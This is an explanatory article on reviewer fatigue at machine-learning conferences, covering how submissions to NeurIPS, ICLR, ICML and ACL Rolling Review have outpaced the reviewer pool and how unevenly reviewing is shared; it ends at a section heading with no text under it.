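# Reviewer fatigue at machine-learning conferences and how a surge of weak submissions worsens it

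## How machine-learning conferences review papers

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at large annual conferences. Each conference selects papers by peer review, in which other researchers in the field read the submissions and judge which to accept. The best-known general conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Conferences in neighbouring fields such as computer vision and natural language processing work in much the same way. Reviewers are unpaid, and many have their own papers under review at the same time. Submissions are now growing faster than the number of qualified reviewers, and the resulting strain on reviewers is called reviewer fatigue.

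In computer science, conference papers count towards jobs and promotions, whereas other sciences rely on journal papers. *Beyond Journals* (2026), a study of research evaluation in Hungary, cites a German Research Foundation finding that computer science is the only field in which conference papers have a central role. In 1999 the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, told tenure committees in *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* that the field prefers conference publication. Its newer guidance, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025), still ranks conferences equal to or above journals. According to *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (2021), a history of conference publishing in American computing, academics whose conference papers were already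 influential probably had little reason to move to the newer journals.

Acceptance therefore matters a great deal to a paper's authors. In a post explaining its 2027 submission rules, ICLR says institutions use peer review to help allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing resources, among other things. A result's importance may take years to become clear, and publication serves as the signal in the meantime.

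### One review cycle

Four levels of people run each review cycle. The table gives the workloads that *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (Kuznetsov, Afzal and colleagues, 2024) describes as typical of AI conferences.

| Role | Job | Typical load |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Reads papers, writes a report on each and scores it | 3–6 papers |
| Area chair | Oversees the reviews of a batch of papers and recommends decisions | 10–20 papers |
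| Senior area chair | Oversees area chairs and evens out their standards | 20–50 papers |
| Program chairs | Set the rules, recruit reviewers, make the final decisions | 2–4 people for the whole conference |

Senior area chairs may well oversee more papers by now. NeurIPS assigns each of them about ten area chairs in 2026, which would come to 100–200 papers if each area chair handles 10–20.

The official calendar of ICLR 2026 allowed about four months between the paper deadline on 24 September 2025 and decisions on 22 January 2026. Submissions are anonymous, and authors do not learn who reviewed them. Authors may not have the same paper under review at two such venues at once.

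Software and organisers first check each submission for length, format and anonymity. The chairs can desk-reject a paper that fails, which means rejecting it without full review. In the 2026 cycle, ICLR desk-rejected 779 of its 19,525 valid submissions (about 4%), some for citing publications that do not exist. A weak paper that follows the rules still goes to reviewers. Conferences also use desk rejection as a punishment later in the cycle. NeurIPS, for example, reserves the right to reject the papers of authors who grossly neglect their reviewing.

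Next comes assignment. Reviewers look through the abstracts and place bids, which record how willing they are to take each paper. Software separately scores how well each paper matches each reviewer's expertise. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, set out the classical calculation. Let S(p, r) be the similarity score of paper p and reviewer r, and let x(p, r) be 1 if that reviewer gets that paper and 0 if not. The program then looks for the assignment that

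maximises Σ S(p, r) · x(p, r)

while giving every paper its required number of reviews, keeping every reviewer at or below a maximum load, and excluding pairs with a conflict of interest. Bids adjust the scores. In the convention that Cui and colleagues follow, the bid becomes an exponent on a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.6 rises to 0.88 if the reviewer is "eager" (exponent 0.25) and drops almost to zero if the reviewer is "not willing" (exponent 20).

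Chairs can give every paper the required number of reviews only if the reviewers' combined capacity is large enough. Otherwise they must recruit more reviewers, raise the maximum load or accept fewer reviews per paper. Even when the pool is just large enough, the matches are worse, because the best-suited reviewers reach their maximum load and the remaining papers go to less suitable ones.

Reviewers then work independently. ICLR gave them a little over three weeks, from 10 October to 1 November 2025. The NeurIPS form asks for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, separate scores for quality, clarity, significance and originality, an overall score from 1 to 6, and a statement of the reviewer's confidence. Reviewers judge whether the paper's claims are correct, which ICLR calls mostly objective but sometimes a huge amount of work to verify. They also judge whether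 the result matters, which is a matter of taste.

ICML assigns four reviewers to each paper and requires at least three good reviews, so a paper can still have enough if one reviewer never delivers. For 2026, it set aside eleven days after the review deadline for "emergency" reviewers, whom area chairs recruit to fill the gaps. An area chair who can't find one may have to write the missing review.

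Authors then see the reviews and answer them. NeurIPS accepts only written responses, while ICLR also allows a revised paper during the discussion. Reviewers read the answers, talk among themselves and with the area chair, and may change their scores. The area chair weighs all of this in a short report, called a meta-review, that ends in a recommendation. Senior area chairs compare recommendations across their group, focusing on borderline cases, and the program chairs settle the final list. During the discussion stage of ICLR's 2026 cycle, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the process, and published the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. The program chairs reset the scores, froze the discussion and gave every paper to a new area chair.

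This work is unpaid. In its 2027 call for papers, ICLR describes its review process as "an enormous amount of volunteer work by thousands of people". Reviewing is no longer entirely voluntary, though, because reciprocal reviewing requires authors who submit papers to supply reviewing in return. ICML required each 2026 submission to include a nomination for a qualified reviewer, defined as someone with the research experience of a second-year graduate student and at least two published papers as a primary author. Some papers have no such author, so they add to the demand for reviews without supplying a reviewer.

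### Why the load builds up

A conference has one submission deadline, so it needs reviewers for every paper at once, whereas a journal receives papers all year and its editors can wait for the right reviewer. ICML had two weeks in early 2026 to match papers with reviewers and four more to collect the reviews. Many of those reviewers had just finished papers for the same deadline.

Journal editors can also ask for changes and send the new version back to the same referees, but conferences have no such round. ICLR comes closest by letting authors revise their papers during the discussion. That lasts only a few weeks, though, and under the ICLR rules for 2027 reviewers may ignore changes that depart far from the original. Conferences therefore reject a good paper that needs three more months of experiments, just as they reject a hopeless one.

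A rejected paper goes to the next conference, where new reviewers read it from scratch. ICML's 2026 deadline fell six days after ICLR's scheduled decision date. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for earlier reviews, because doing so could reveal who the authors are. Speed also matters to authors. *Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) argues that research now dates so fast that a paper rejected once is often too stale to be accepted later.

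*Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation of a research community that uses large language models, gives some idea of how much resubmission adds to reviewing. By the tenth simulated year, annual submissions had reached 193 with neither population growth nor resubmission, 364 with growth alone and 489 with resubmission alone. Resubmission alone raised the workload to 6.64 reviews per active researcher. Adding population growth lowered it to 5.48, presumably because newcomers share the reviewing. That drop is too optimistic for the real field, because the simulation divides reviews among all active researchers, whereas real newcomers often lack the experience to review.

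Acceptance rates stay near a quarter of submissions. The rate was 24.5% at NeurIPS 2025, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), and 27.4% at ICLR 2026. (ICLR's rate counts withdrawn papers in the total. Among the 13,763 papers that reached a decision, it accepted 39%.) Rates stay low partly because most conferences promise a presentation slot to every accepted paper, so the size of the venue limits the number of acceptances, as *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) points out. Individual reviewers have no quota, and NeurIPS tells them they may recommend accepting every paper they get, but senior area chairs take target acceptance rates into account, according to Kuznetsov and colleagues. While the rate stays near a quarter, roughly three of every four additional submissions end in rejection or withdrawal, and many of those papers will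 need reviewers again within months.

### Counting the load

"Review load" can mean the total number of reviews a conference needs or the average number per reviewer. A simple formula connects them:

reviews per reviewer = submissions × reviews per paper ÷ reviewers

For ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of about 4.2 each. The total almost certainly includes reviews of papers that were later withdrawn, because it works out to about four reviews, the usual number, for each of the 18,746 submissions that were not desk-rejected. Counting only the papers that reached a decision would give an implausible 5.5 reviews per paper.

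If submissions rose by 20% and the reviewer pool by 10%, with four reviews per paper as before, the formula gives an average of 4.6 papers per reviewer, up from 4.2. A conference can keep the average from rising only by adding reviewers as fast as submissions grow, reviewing fewer papers or giving each paper fewer reviews. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the work is divided among reviewers.

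### Overload, fatigue and burnout

People who write about reviewing often use these three words interchangeably, but they make different claims.

Reviewer overload means more assigned reviewing than a person can do properly in the time given. Establishing it requires comparing the hours that proper reviews take with the hours reviewers have, not just counting assigned papers. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a proper review takes two hours, which would put the average ICLR 2026 reviewer at about eight and a half hours over three weeks. By that estimate alone, the average reviewer was not overloaded. But two hours is probably too low. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) cites a figure that 88% of reviewers spend more than two hours on a single journal paper. The estimate also leaves out the weeks of discussion and any reviewing for other conferences.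 Some reviewers also have much more to do than the average. ICML aimed for five or six papers per reviewer in 2026 and offered no reduced loads.

Reviewer fatigue is a decline in reviewers' willingness or effort that results from repeated or excessive reviewing. The best evidence of it is that, over time, the same people decline more invitations, submit later or write less thorough reviews as they do more reviewing. A drop in the average quality of reviews is much weaker evidence, because it can have other causes. Kuznetsov and colleagues attribute hasty reviews to a mixture of inexperience, the difficulty of the task and time pressure, and a conference's reviews could get worse if it doubled its pool with first-time reviewers, even if no one became fatigued.

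Burnout is lasting exhaustion and detachment from the work. A late or careless review is not evidence of burnout, since the reviewer may only have had a bad month or a thesis to finish. To measure burnout, researchers would have to question reviewers directly, ideally with an established burnout questionnaire, and question them again later to learn whether it lasts. They would also have to separate the effects of reviewing from those of the rest of an academic job, which can be exhausting on its own.

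## Submissions are growing faster than the supply of reviewers

In the 2026 cycles, submissions grew much faster than the reviewer pool at the venues that publish both counts, and early numbers for 2027 are higher again.

### The large general conferences

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The 2025 figure counts only valid papers in the main track, not those in the separate tracks for datasets and position papers. Submissions grew by an average of about 18% a year over those five years.

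Two submission totals for NeurIPS 2026 are in circulation, and neither comes from NeurIPS. Arbuzov and colleagues give 30,709, up 42% in one year, and cite the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, a Japanese research institute. Raffel's post *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (2026) gives around 40,000 without a source. That count may include other tracks or papers that dropped out before review, although the post's figure for the year before, "around 20,000", fits the main track alone. The 30,709 figure is safer to use because readers can trace it.

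The NeurIPS program chairs counted 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs for 2025, which works out to about 13 papers per area chair. A fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) lists 21,921 reviewers and 1,985 area chairs, probably because it adds up the committees of all three tracks, so dividing the main track's papers by those totals would understate the load. If the 2026 figure of 30,709 submissions is right, NeurIPS needed about 8,700 more reviewers than in 2025 to keep the same number of papers per reviewer.

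ICLR offers a cleaner comparison, because its fact sheet covers two cycles (ICLR, 2026). Submissions rose by 68%, while the number of reviewers rose by 18%. At four reviews per paper, the average load rose from 2.5 to 3.6 reviews per reviewer. About 3,600 of the reviewers listed for 2026 wrote no reviews, so the average among those who did was higher, at about 4.2. The others may have been assigned no papers or may not have submitted their reviews.

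ICLR doubled its number of area chairs in one year, and the papers per area chair fell from 14.1 to 11.9. But it added only eight senior area chairs, going from 71 to 79, so each oversaw about 247 papers, up from 163.

Submissions to ICML more than doubled from 2025 to 2026, according to Briefly's *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*, a summary of a *Nature* news story. ICML 2026 had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). With four reviewers per paper, each reviewer would have about 5.6 papers, consistent with ICML's stated aim of five or six.

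| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Area chairs | Submissions per reviewer | Submissions per area chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 823 | 0.63 | 14.1 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | 1,634 | 0.90 | 11.9 |
| NeurIPS 2025 (main track) | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1,663 | 1.05 | 13.0 |
| ICML 2026 | over 24,000 | 17,000 | n/a | about 1.4 | n/a |

ICLR 2027 appears to have received far more submissions than ICLR 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a *Nature* report that submissions for 2027 looked set to exceed 60,000, and the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) also wrote of 60,000 in a social-media post after the deadline. Hiemstra attached a screenshot of a post by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, who wrote that ICLR 2027 received more submissions than all the earlier conferences combined. The last entry in Zhou's table, 55,972 for 2026, is presumably the running total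 for 2013 to 2026, since ICLR 2026 alone had 19,525 submissions. That would put the 2027 count above 55,972. The figure of 60,000 is second-hand and rounded, and it may include papers that break the format rules, which the 19,525 excludes.

Even allowing for that, submissions have roughly tripled in a year. At four reviews each, 60,000 papers would need about 240,000 reviews, compared with the 76,139 that ICLR collected in 2026. If the reviewer pool grew by another 18%, each reviewer would have to write more than nine reviews. Desk rejections and withdrawals will reduce that load, but they would have to remove well over half of the papers to bring it back to 3.6 reviews per person.

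### ACL Rolling Review in 2026

The clearest case comes from natural language processing. The main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) share one reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review (ARR). Authors submit to one of several cycles a year and can then commit the reviewed paper to a participating conference. In June 2026, ARR's editors and program chairs explained to authors why they were suddenly getting so many papers to review. ARR's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) gives the counts for two cycles four months apart. The ratios in the table assume three reviews per paper, the number Reiter's *What is the purpose of ACL conferences?* gives for ARR.

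| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +0.6% |
| Papers per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 | +61% |
| Reviews per reviewer | 3.7 | 4.8 | +32% |

To keep workloads at their January level, ARR would have needed about 3,400 more reviewers and about 875 more area chairs than it had in May. It had gained nine area chairs since January.

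Another reason the 4.8 is approximate is that ARR lowered its threshold for reviewers during the May cycle, and the editors do not state whether the 10,636 includes the reviewers this added. If it doesn't, the average load was somewhat lower, and some of the reviews came from less qualified people.

Part of the 62% could be seasonal, because January and May serve different conference deadlines and the editors advise authors to use lower-demand cycles. But Reiter, who co-edits one of the ACL's journals, puts the equivalent 2025 cycle at about 8,000 submissions, which means that submissions more than doubled in a year. Reiter gives no reviewer count for that cycle, so the rise in load per reviewer over the year is unknown.

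The organisers had to act within days. They lowered the qualification threshold and assigned more reviews to authors who had submitted several papers, having decided against giving every qualified author the same load. They acknowledged that this might make the reviews worse.

Many authors were angry, partly because they had filled in a form asking for a low reviewing load. The form applied only to volunteers, not to authors, who owe reviews in return for submitting, but ARR had not made that clear. The warning also came late, because ARR cannot count its available reviewers until it has checked the authors' qualifications, which takes several days after the deadline. The editors apologised but refused to reduce anyone's assignment, because they could find no volunteers to take over the work. They did let authors withdraw a paper without the usual penalty and resubmit it in the next cycle,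 though this only postpones the reviewing. They added that the ACL was considering limits on submissions for the first time in its history.

### Why supply lags

ICLR's program chairs explain their 2027 rules by arguing that a newcomer can submit a paper immediately but needs years to become a competent reviewer. In a field of constant size, they write, there should eventually be enough qualified reviewers to cover every paper. A field that grows very quickly has many more newcomers than experts, and early-career researchers may not be able to spot common mistakes in experimental design or judge whether a finding is new.

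A small calculation makes the lag concrete. Suppose that the number of researchers grows by a fraction g each year, that each of them submits s papers a year, and that newcomers need T years before they can review. Ignoring people who leave, the qualified reviewers today are the people who were already in the field T years ago, so

submissions per qualified reviewer = s × (1 + g)^T

If each researcher submits one paper and the field isn't growing, the ratio of submissions to trained reviewers is 1. If the field grows by 20% a year and training takes three years, the ratio is 1.7, and with 40% growth it is 2.7. Growth at a steady rate keeps the ratio high but doesn't raise it further. The ratio rises while growth is accelerating, and it rises immediately when each researcher starts to submit more papers. New researchers become reviewers after a few years, but extra papers from existing researchers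 add no reviewers.

Conferences can enlarge their committees faster than this, but only by choosing people they would not have chosen before. NeurIPS recruited more of its 2025 area chairs from self-nominations, so it had more first-time area chairs than usual. Its program chairs warn that recruiting on this scale makes less experienced people more likely to review and handle papers. ICLR cannot have trained 800 new area chairs between 2025 and 2026. It must have found them among people who already had some experience, perhaps by asking less of them than before. ARR openly lowered its threshold for reviewers. A committee can therefore grow as fast as submissions while the average experience of its members falls, a decline that headcounts don't measure.

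Reviewers also need expertise in the right subject. The NeurIPS chairs point out that the conference now draws people from fields as far apart as statistical physics and psychology, and that topics such as large language models have grown very quickly. Even experienced reviewers may struggle with the newest topics, because the community of experts is still forming.

The counts probably also overstate the total supply of reviewers. The same researcher may review for ICLR in October, ICML in February and NeurIPS in the summer, and each conference counts that person once. Adding the three pools would count many people two or three times, while every submission still needs its own set of reviews at each conference.

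### What is driving the growth

For most of the past decade, the simplest explanation for the growth in submissions was that more people were doing machine-learning research. ICLR's chairs note that much of the growth came before AI tools were good enough to play a substantive part in research. Attendance at NeurIPS also grew, from 13,000 participants in 2019, the last year before the pandemic moved it online, to about 26,400 registrations in 2025. It roughly doubled in those six years, while submissions more than doubled in the last five. Attendance is a crude measure of the number of researchers, since students and recruiters often attend without submitting anything.

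In the past year, submissions to ARR and ICML more than doubled, and submissions to ICLR roughly tripled. The number of machine-learning researchers surely did not double, so either researchers now submit more papers each, or many people who used to publish elsewhere, or not at all, have begun submitting to these venues.

Resubmission looks like an obvious candidate, because conferences reject most papers and many of them come back. Its effect is easy to work out. Let N be the number of new papers in each cycle, a the acceptance rate and r the share of rejected papers that authors send in again. Once the flow settles, the total S satisfies S = N + r(1 − a)S, which gives

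S = N ÷ (1 − r(1 − a))

ICLR's submissions rose by 68% in one year, and its falling acceptance rate explains only a small part of that growth. The rate fell from 32% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Even if authors resubmitted four out of five rejected papers (an assumed figure, and probably a high one), that fall would raise total submissions by only about 10% in the long run. Under the same assumption, each new paper eventually produces about 2.4 submissions over several rounds, so a surge in new papers keeps adding to the load after it has ended.

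The number of new papers is rising quickly. The best evidence is arXiv, the website where researchers post papers without peer review. Authors normally post a paper there once, however many conferences reject it, so its totals leave out resubmissions. It received 40,363 papers in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier, and Avasthi (2026) adds that its AI category grew more than sixfold over that time. Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that arXiv's moderators are struggling too. In October arXiv began to limit each person to two submissions a month, but it still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This suggests that a few very prolific people were not behind most of the growth, although co-authors can get around the limit by taking turns to submit.

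Reiter suspects that much of ARR's growth comes from researchers who need a certain number of papers in good venues to start or finish a PhD, get a job or win promotion. The pressure to publish starts early. In China, 侯 (2026), in *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生*, reported on an appeal for "slow research" that urged university teachers not to choose graduate students by how many papers they have. The article's headline describes undergraduates who cannot slow down.

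But researchers have needed publications for decades, and constant pressure would produce a fairly constant number of papers per person. A sudden jump means that either the pressure has risen or papers have become easier to write. ICLR's chairs think both have happened. They describe academic and industry jobs as increasingly competitive, and say that both new and established researchers feel pushed to use AI tools to produce far more papers than the field can review. Some researchers also submit several papers on closely related topics. ICML tightened its rules on this for 2026 and now requires such papers by the same author to cite and discuss one another.

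AI tools fit the timing best. Raffel gave a coding agent a few starting papers and a general outline of the research process, and got a plausible submission after a few hours on one machine. That is one person's informal experiment, but it shows how little work a paper can now take. According to Briefly's summary, a study published in *Science* linked the use of large language models to increases in researchers' output of up to 89.3%. Even if every researcher gained that much, total output would less than double. However, the study came out in December 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. The tools also help people who could not previously have written a paper. ICLR's chairs report that much of the recent rise across machine-learning venues comes from no-reviewer submissions, papers on which no author is qualified to review.

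The evidence that AI tools contributed to the growth is still circumstantial, and none of these accounts shows how much of it each cause explains. Most likely, the tools made papers much easier to write for people who already had strong career reasons to write them. If so, the reviewer shortage will not correct itself as newcomers gain experience, because much of the increase comes from people writing more papers each.

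ARR's editors concluded that too many "good-faith, properly formatted research papers" were arriving for the system to handle in some cycles, which they called a "luxury problem" of a community that is too productive. Growth in submissions therefore does not necessarily mean that most of the new papers are spam. The editors' view deserves weight because they had seen the submissions, but they were writing to authors whom they had just burdened with extra work, and they gave no breakdown of quality. Good-faith papers can also be weak. Reiter suspects that most papers published at ACL conferences are scientifically mediocre.

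Authors' intentions make little difference to the reviewing load, though, because an honest paper needs three reviewers just as a careless one does. If ARR had removed a fifth of its May submissions before review, each reviewer would still have had 3.9 reviews to write and each area chair 9.6 papers to handle, both more than in January.

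## How unevenly reviewing is divided among researchers

An average of 4.2 reviews per person at ICLR 2026 could mean that 18,000 people wrote about four each, or that a few thousand wrote most of them while many others wrote one. People who write about peer review often assume that the work is divided very unevenly. The common claim that about 20% of researchers do more than 90% of it comes from a study outside machine learning and exaggerates what that study found. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an ICML position paper on AI-generated submissions, repeats the claim and adds that the imbalance leads to "widespread burnout".

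### Where the claim comes from

Shan and colleagues took their figure on reviewer workload from an AI-generated paper, *Impact of AI on the Peer Review Processes* (So, 2025). In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) explain that they invented the name Rachel So and published a series of AI-generated papers under it to see how academics would treat an AI author. Their list of these papers includes the one on peer review, which ends with a note describing its author as "an AI scientist". Shan and colleagues, whose ICML paper warns about floods of AI-generated papers, apparently didn't notice.

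*The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature* (Kovanis, Porcher and colleagues, 2016) estimated that 20% of researchers did between 69% and 94% of the reviews for biomedical journals in 2015, depending on who counts as a researcher. The AI-generated paper cites this real study for its figure of "over 90%", which keeps only the top of the range, and leaves out the field and year. Kovanis and colleagues also did not measure burnout. They wrote only that the busiest reviewers "may be overworked".

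### How Kovanis and colleagues made their estimate

No register of all journal reviews exists, so Kovanis and colleagues modelled how many the journals needed. They started from the 1.1 million articles that MEDLINE, the main index of biomedical journals, listed for 2015. They added the submissions that were never published, which they assumed to be 20% of the total, and used a 2009 survey to estimate how often authors resubmit a paper before a journal accepts it. They assumed that editors reject 25% of submissions without review, that each round of review uses 2.5 reviewers on average, and that 90% of reviewed papers go through a second round. The model gave an estimate of about 9.0 million reviews.

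The model estimates the number of reviewers from the total number of reviews and the number one person writes in a year. The second figure comes from Publons, a website where researchers record their reviews to get credit for them. Publons users who reviewed in 2015 wrote about five reviews each on average (9.0 million reviews divided by the model's 1.8 million reviewers), although 42% of them recorded only one.

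Kovanis and colleagues then counted potential reviewers among authors in MEDLINE, because editors usually invite people who have published. They used four definitions of a potential reviewer. The last column of the table, calculated from the surplus, gives the share of each pool that had to review.

| Who counts as a potential reviewer | Surplus over the number needed | Share who had to review |
|---|---|---|
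| Any author of a paper that year | 249% | 29% |
| First or last author of a paper in the past three years | 234% | 30% |
| First, second or last author of a paper that year | 64% | 61% |
| First or last author of a paper that year | 15% | 87% |

The most active 20% of researchers wrote between 69% and 94% of reviews, depending on the size of the pool, which ranges from 2.1 million to 6.4 million people. For every pool size, the model has the same 1.8 million people writing the same 9.0 million reviews, and only the number of people who wrote none changes. In the largest pool, 20% of all researchers is about 1.3 million people, or roughly 70% of everyone who reviewed. The other 30% of reviewers wrote one review each, or about 6% of the total, so the top 20% wrote 94%. In the smallest pool, 20% of researchers is only about 23% of those who reviewed, and they wrote 69%.

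The surplus depends on the same choice. A surplus of 249% means that for every person who had to review, there were about two and a half more who had published that year and, in the model, did not review. The model treats all of them as available, able to judge the papers and willing to review as much as the others. Kovanis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess whether reviewers had the right expertise. The result also depends on the data on reviews per person. When they replaced the Publons data with records from a single journal, *Nature Materials*, whose reviewers wrote fewer reviews each, the strictest definition gave a shortage, with demand 120% above supply. They consider that case extreme because most reviewers work for more than one journal.

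The study's estimates of hours cover only people who reviewed, so they don't depend on a guess about how many people never review. Of those who reviewed, 70% spent 1% or less of their research time on it, while the busiest 5% spent 13% or more. For a full-time researcher, 13% is about 245 hours a year, or six working weeks. The busiest 5% supplied about 30% of all the hours. This is probably the study's most useful finding for anyone worried about overload, since it identifies a group with a heavy load without relying on such a guess.

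### Why the share depends on who is counted

Suppose ten people write 50 reviews between them: 15, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The table below holds these counts fixed and varies only the number of colleagues in the population who wrote no reviews.

| Population | Top 20% | Share of reviews by the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 reviewers | 2 people | 50% |
| The 10 reviewers and 10 non-reviewers | 4 people | 70% |
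| The 10 reviewers and 40 non-reviewers | 10 people | 100% |

A statement that "20% of researchers" do most of the reviewing needs a definition of "researchers" before anyone can compare it with another figure.

Preston and Culley, in *A Comparison of Reviewer Contribution Distributions in Publons*, checked the estimate against a newer copy of the same website's records for 2015. They removed about two-thirds of the reviewers because their records were probably incomplete, which left 11,648. Among these people, 20% did 59% of the reviews, and the figure for biomedical fields alone was 51%. They concluded that reviewing was more evenly spread than Kovanis and colleagues had suggested. Part of that difference is only a change of denominator, though, because everybody in their sample had written at least one review. The closest comparison in the earlier study is its smallest pool, where most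 people reviewed and the top 20% did 69%. Against that figure the gap is about ten points, and differences in how the two teams cleaned the data could account for it. (Both authors worked for Publons.)

A later report from the same company, Publons' *Global State of Peer Review* (2018), found that about 10% of its reviewers accounted for about 50% of its records. The figure also leaves out people who never review. The report doesn't state what period the figure covers. If it covers several years, long-time reviewers will weigh more heavily than they would in a single year.

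Publons users record their own reviews, so the site may attract people who review a lot. Kovanis and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since so many users recorded only one review, but they could not rule it out.

At journals, some of the imbalance comes from whom editors invite. Publons found that 96% of the editors in its data worked in eleven established research countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Editors chose a reviewer from their own country in 38% of cases, compared with the 14% expected by chance. Researchers in emerging countries such as China and India reviewed less than their output of papers would predict, yet they accepted invitations more often (57% against 50%). Many of them would probably have reviewed more if asked.

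Machine-learning conferences assign papers with software, limit each reviewer's load, and now require authors to review in return for submitting. A conference can therefore reach many people a journal editor would never have thought of, and it can stop one person from receiving 30 papers. The way reviews are distributed at journals is therefore a poor guide to conferences.

### What is known for machine learning

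No study has measured how reviewing is divided among machine-learning researchers. ICLR publishes every review without the reviewer's name, so outsiders can count the reviews but not how many each person wrote. OpenReview must have the data, because its software records the assignments, but neither it nor the conferences have published the distribution. *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research* (2025) includes a chart of ICLR reviewer numbers, but it calculates them by assuming that each person writes three reviews, so the chart can't show how many they actually write.

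*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) similarly argues that the ICLR 2026 totals do not show that any particular reviewer's load rose. It says a proper estimate would need data on assignments, the time reviewers spend, what they have to verify, and the submissions.

Within a single conference, reviewing is almost certainly divided much more evenly than in the journal figures. For 20% of ICLR 2026's reviewers to have written 90% of its reviews, each would have needed to write about 19 in three weeks, which rules out the popular claim for a single conference. If they had written twice the average, they would have produced 40%. Reviewing could still be uneven over a whole year, because some researchers serve at several conferences and some authors never review.

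The best evidence on people who serve at several conferences is in an appendix to *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), which compares the published lists of reviewers and area chairs. For each pair of lists, it divides the number of names on both by the number on at least one. The table below converts this score, J, into the share of each list that also appears on the other, using 2J ÷ (1 + J). The shares are approximate because the formula assumes that the two lists are equally long, and they were not.

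| Pair of conferences | Shared reviewers | Shared area chairs |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 and NeurIPS 2023 | 49% | 44% |
| NeurIPS 2023 and ICLR 2024 | 70% | 41% |
| ICML 2023 and ICLR 2024 | 48% | 40% |
| NeurIPS 2022 and NeurIPS 2023 | 57% | 48% |
| ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2024 | 42% | 50% |

ICLR 2024 shared more reviewers with NeurIPS 2023 than with ICLR 2023, possibly because chairs invited people from the most recent list. NeurIPS had finished reviewing only weeks earlier, so many of the same people went straight from one round of reviewing to the next.

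The first three rows give a rough idea of how many people reviewed all year. Three lists of 10,000 names with these overlaps would contain between 15,000 and 18,000 different people, with between 1,900 and 4,800 of them on all three. If every reviewer had the same load at each conference, the people on all three lists would write between 19% and 48% of the reviews. Each of them would write three times as many reviews as someone who served at one conference, but that is still far less uneven than 20% of people doing 90% of the reviewing.

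These overlaps are approximate because the comparison matched exact names, so it counted two researchers with the same name as one person and a researcher who spelled their name two ways as two. The lists show who belonged to a committee, not how many reviews each member wrote. They also predate the surge in submissions and ICLR's reciprocal rule, which began in 2025. Both have brought in many new reviewers, so the overlap may well be smaller now. But the people who still serve everywhere have heavier loads than before. Someone who took an average load at both ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026 wrote about ten reviews in six months.

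*The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed 120 researchers who study how people build software, a neighbouring field that also relies on conferences. Nobody has published an equivalent survey for machine learning. The most common answer, from 38 researchers, was 13 to 24 conference reviews in the past year. Another 22 reported 25 to 36, and 14 reported more than 36, which is over three a month. Across conferences, journals and workshops, the average was somewhere between 25 and 32 reviews. The few PhD students and industry researchers in the sample had lower loads. The survey probably overstates the typical load, because people who care about reviewing are more likely to respond, but it does show that loads vary widely.

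The share of machine-learning authors who review is also unknown. To estimate it, a conference would have to match its full author list against its reviewers and report how many people appear on both. ICLR has done this matching by paper, but not by individual author.

### Papers that bring no reviewer

The most direct evidence so far that reviewing in machine learning is unevenly divided comes from ICLR's program chairs, who published it when explaining their submission limits for 2027. They compared the author lists of the 2026 submissions with the final program committee and found that about 20% of the papers had no author on the committee. These no-reviewer submissions include papers by newcomers and papers by qualified researchers who did not serve.

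About 15% of the no-reviewer submissions had a single author. About 40% had authors who submitted more than one such paper and supplied no reviews. The chairs desk-rejected a quarter of the no-reviewer submissions and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. They describe many of these papers as low-quality or AI-generated, and many others as excellent.

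ICLR had 19,525 valid submissions, so the 20% whose authors supplied no reviewer come to about 3,900 papers. If three-quarters of those went to reviewers and received four reviews each, they took up about 11,700 reviews, or 15% of the total. Without them, the average reviewer would have written about 3.6 reviews instead of 4.2. Most of the load therefore came from papers whose authors supplied a reviewer.

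A quarter of 3,900 is about 975 papers, but ICLR reported only 779 desk rejections for the whole conference. The most likely explanation is that the chairs' newer analysis includes papers they removed for breaking format rules, which are not in the count of valid submissions. The estimate of 11,700 reviews is therefore approximate.

Researchers join the committee by having published before, so comparing the acceptance rates of committee members and newcomers mostly separates experienced authors from inexperienced ones. The newcomers' lower rate therefore doesn't show that they write weak papers because they don't review. It still matters for the workload, because a group that supplies no reviewers has a larger share of its papers rejected, and authors may send many of those to the next conference.

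Based on conversations with other conferences, ICLR expects a much higher share of submissions in 2027 to have no reviewer among their authors. It now limits each author to one such paper.

### Equal numbers of reviews, unequal expertise

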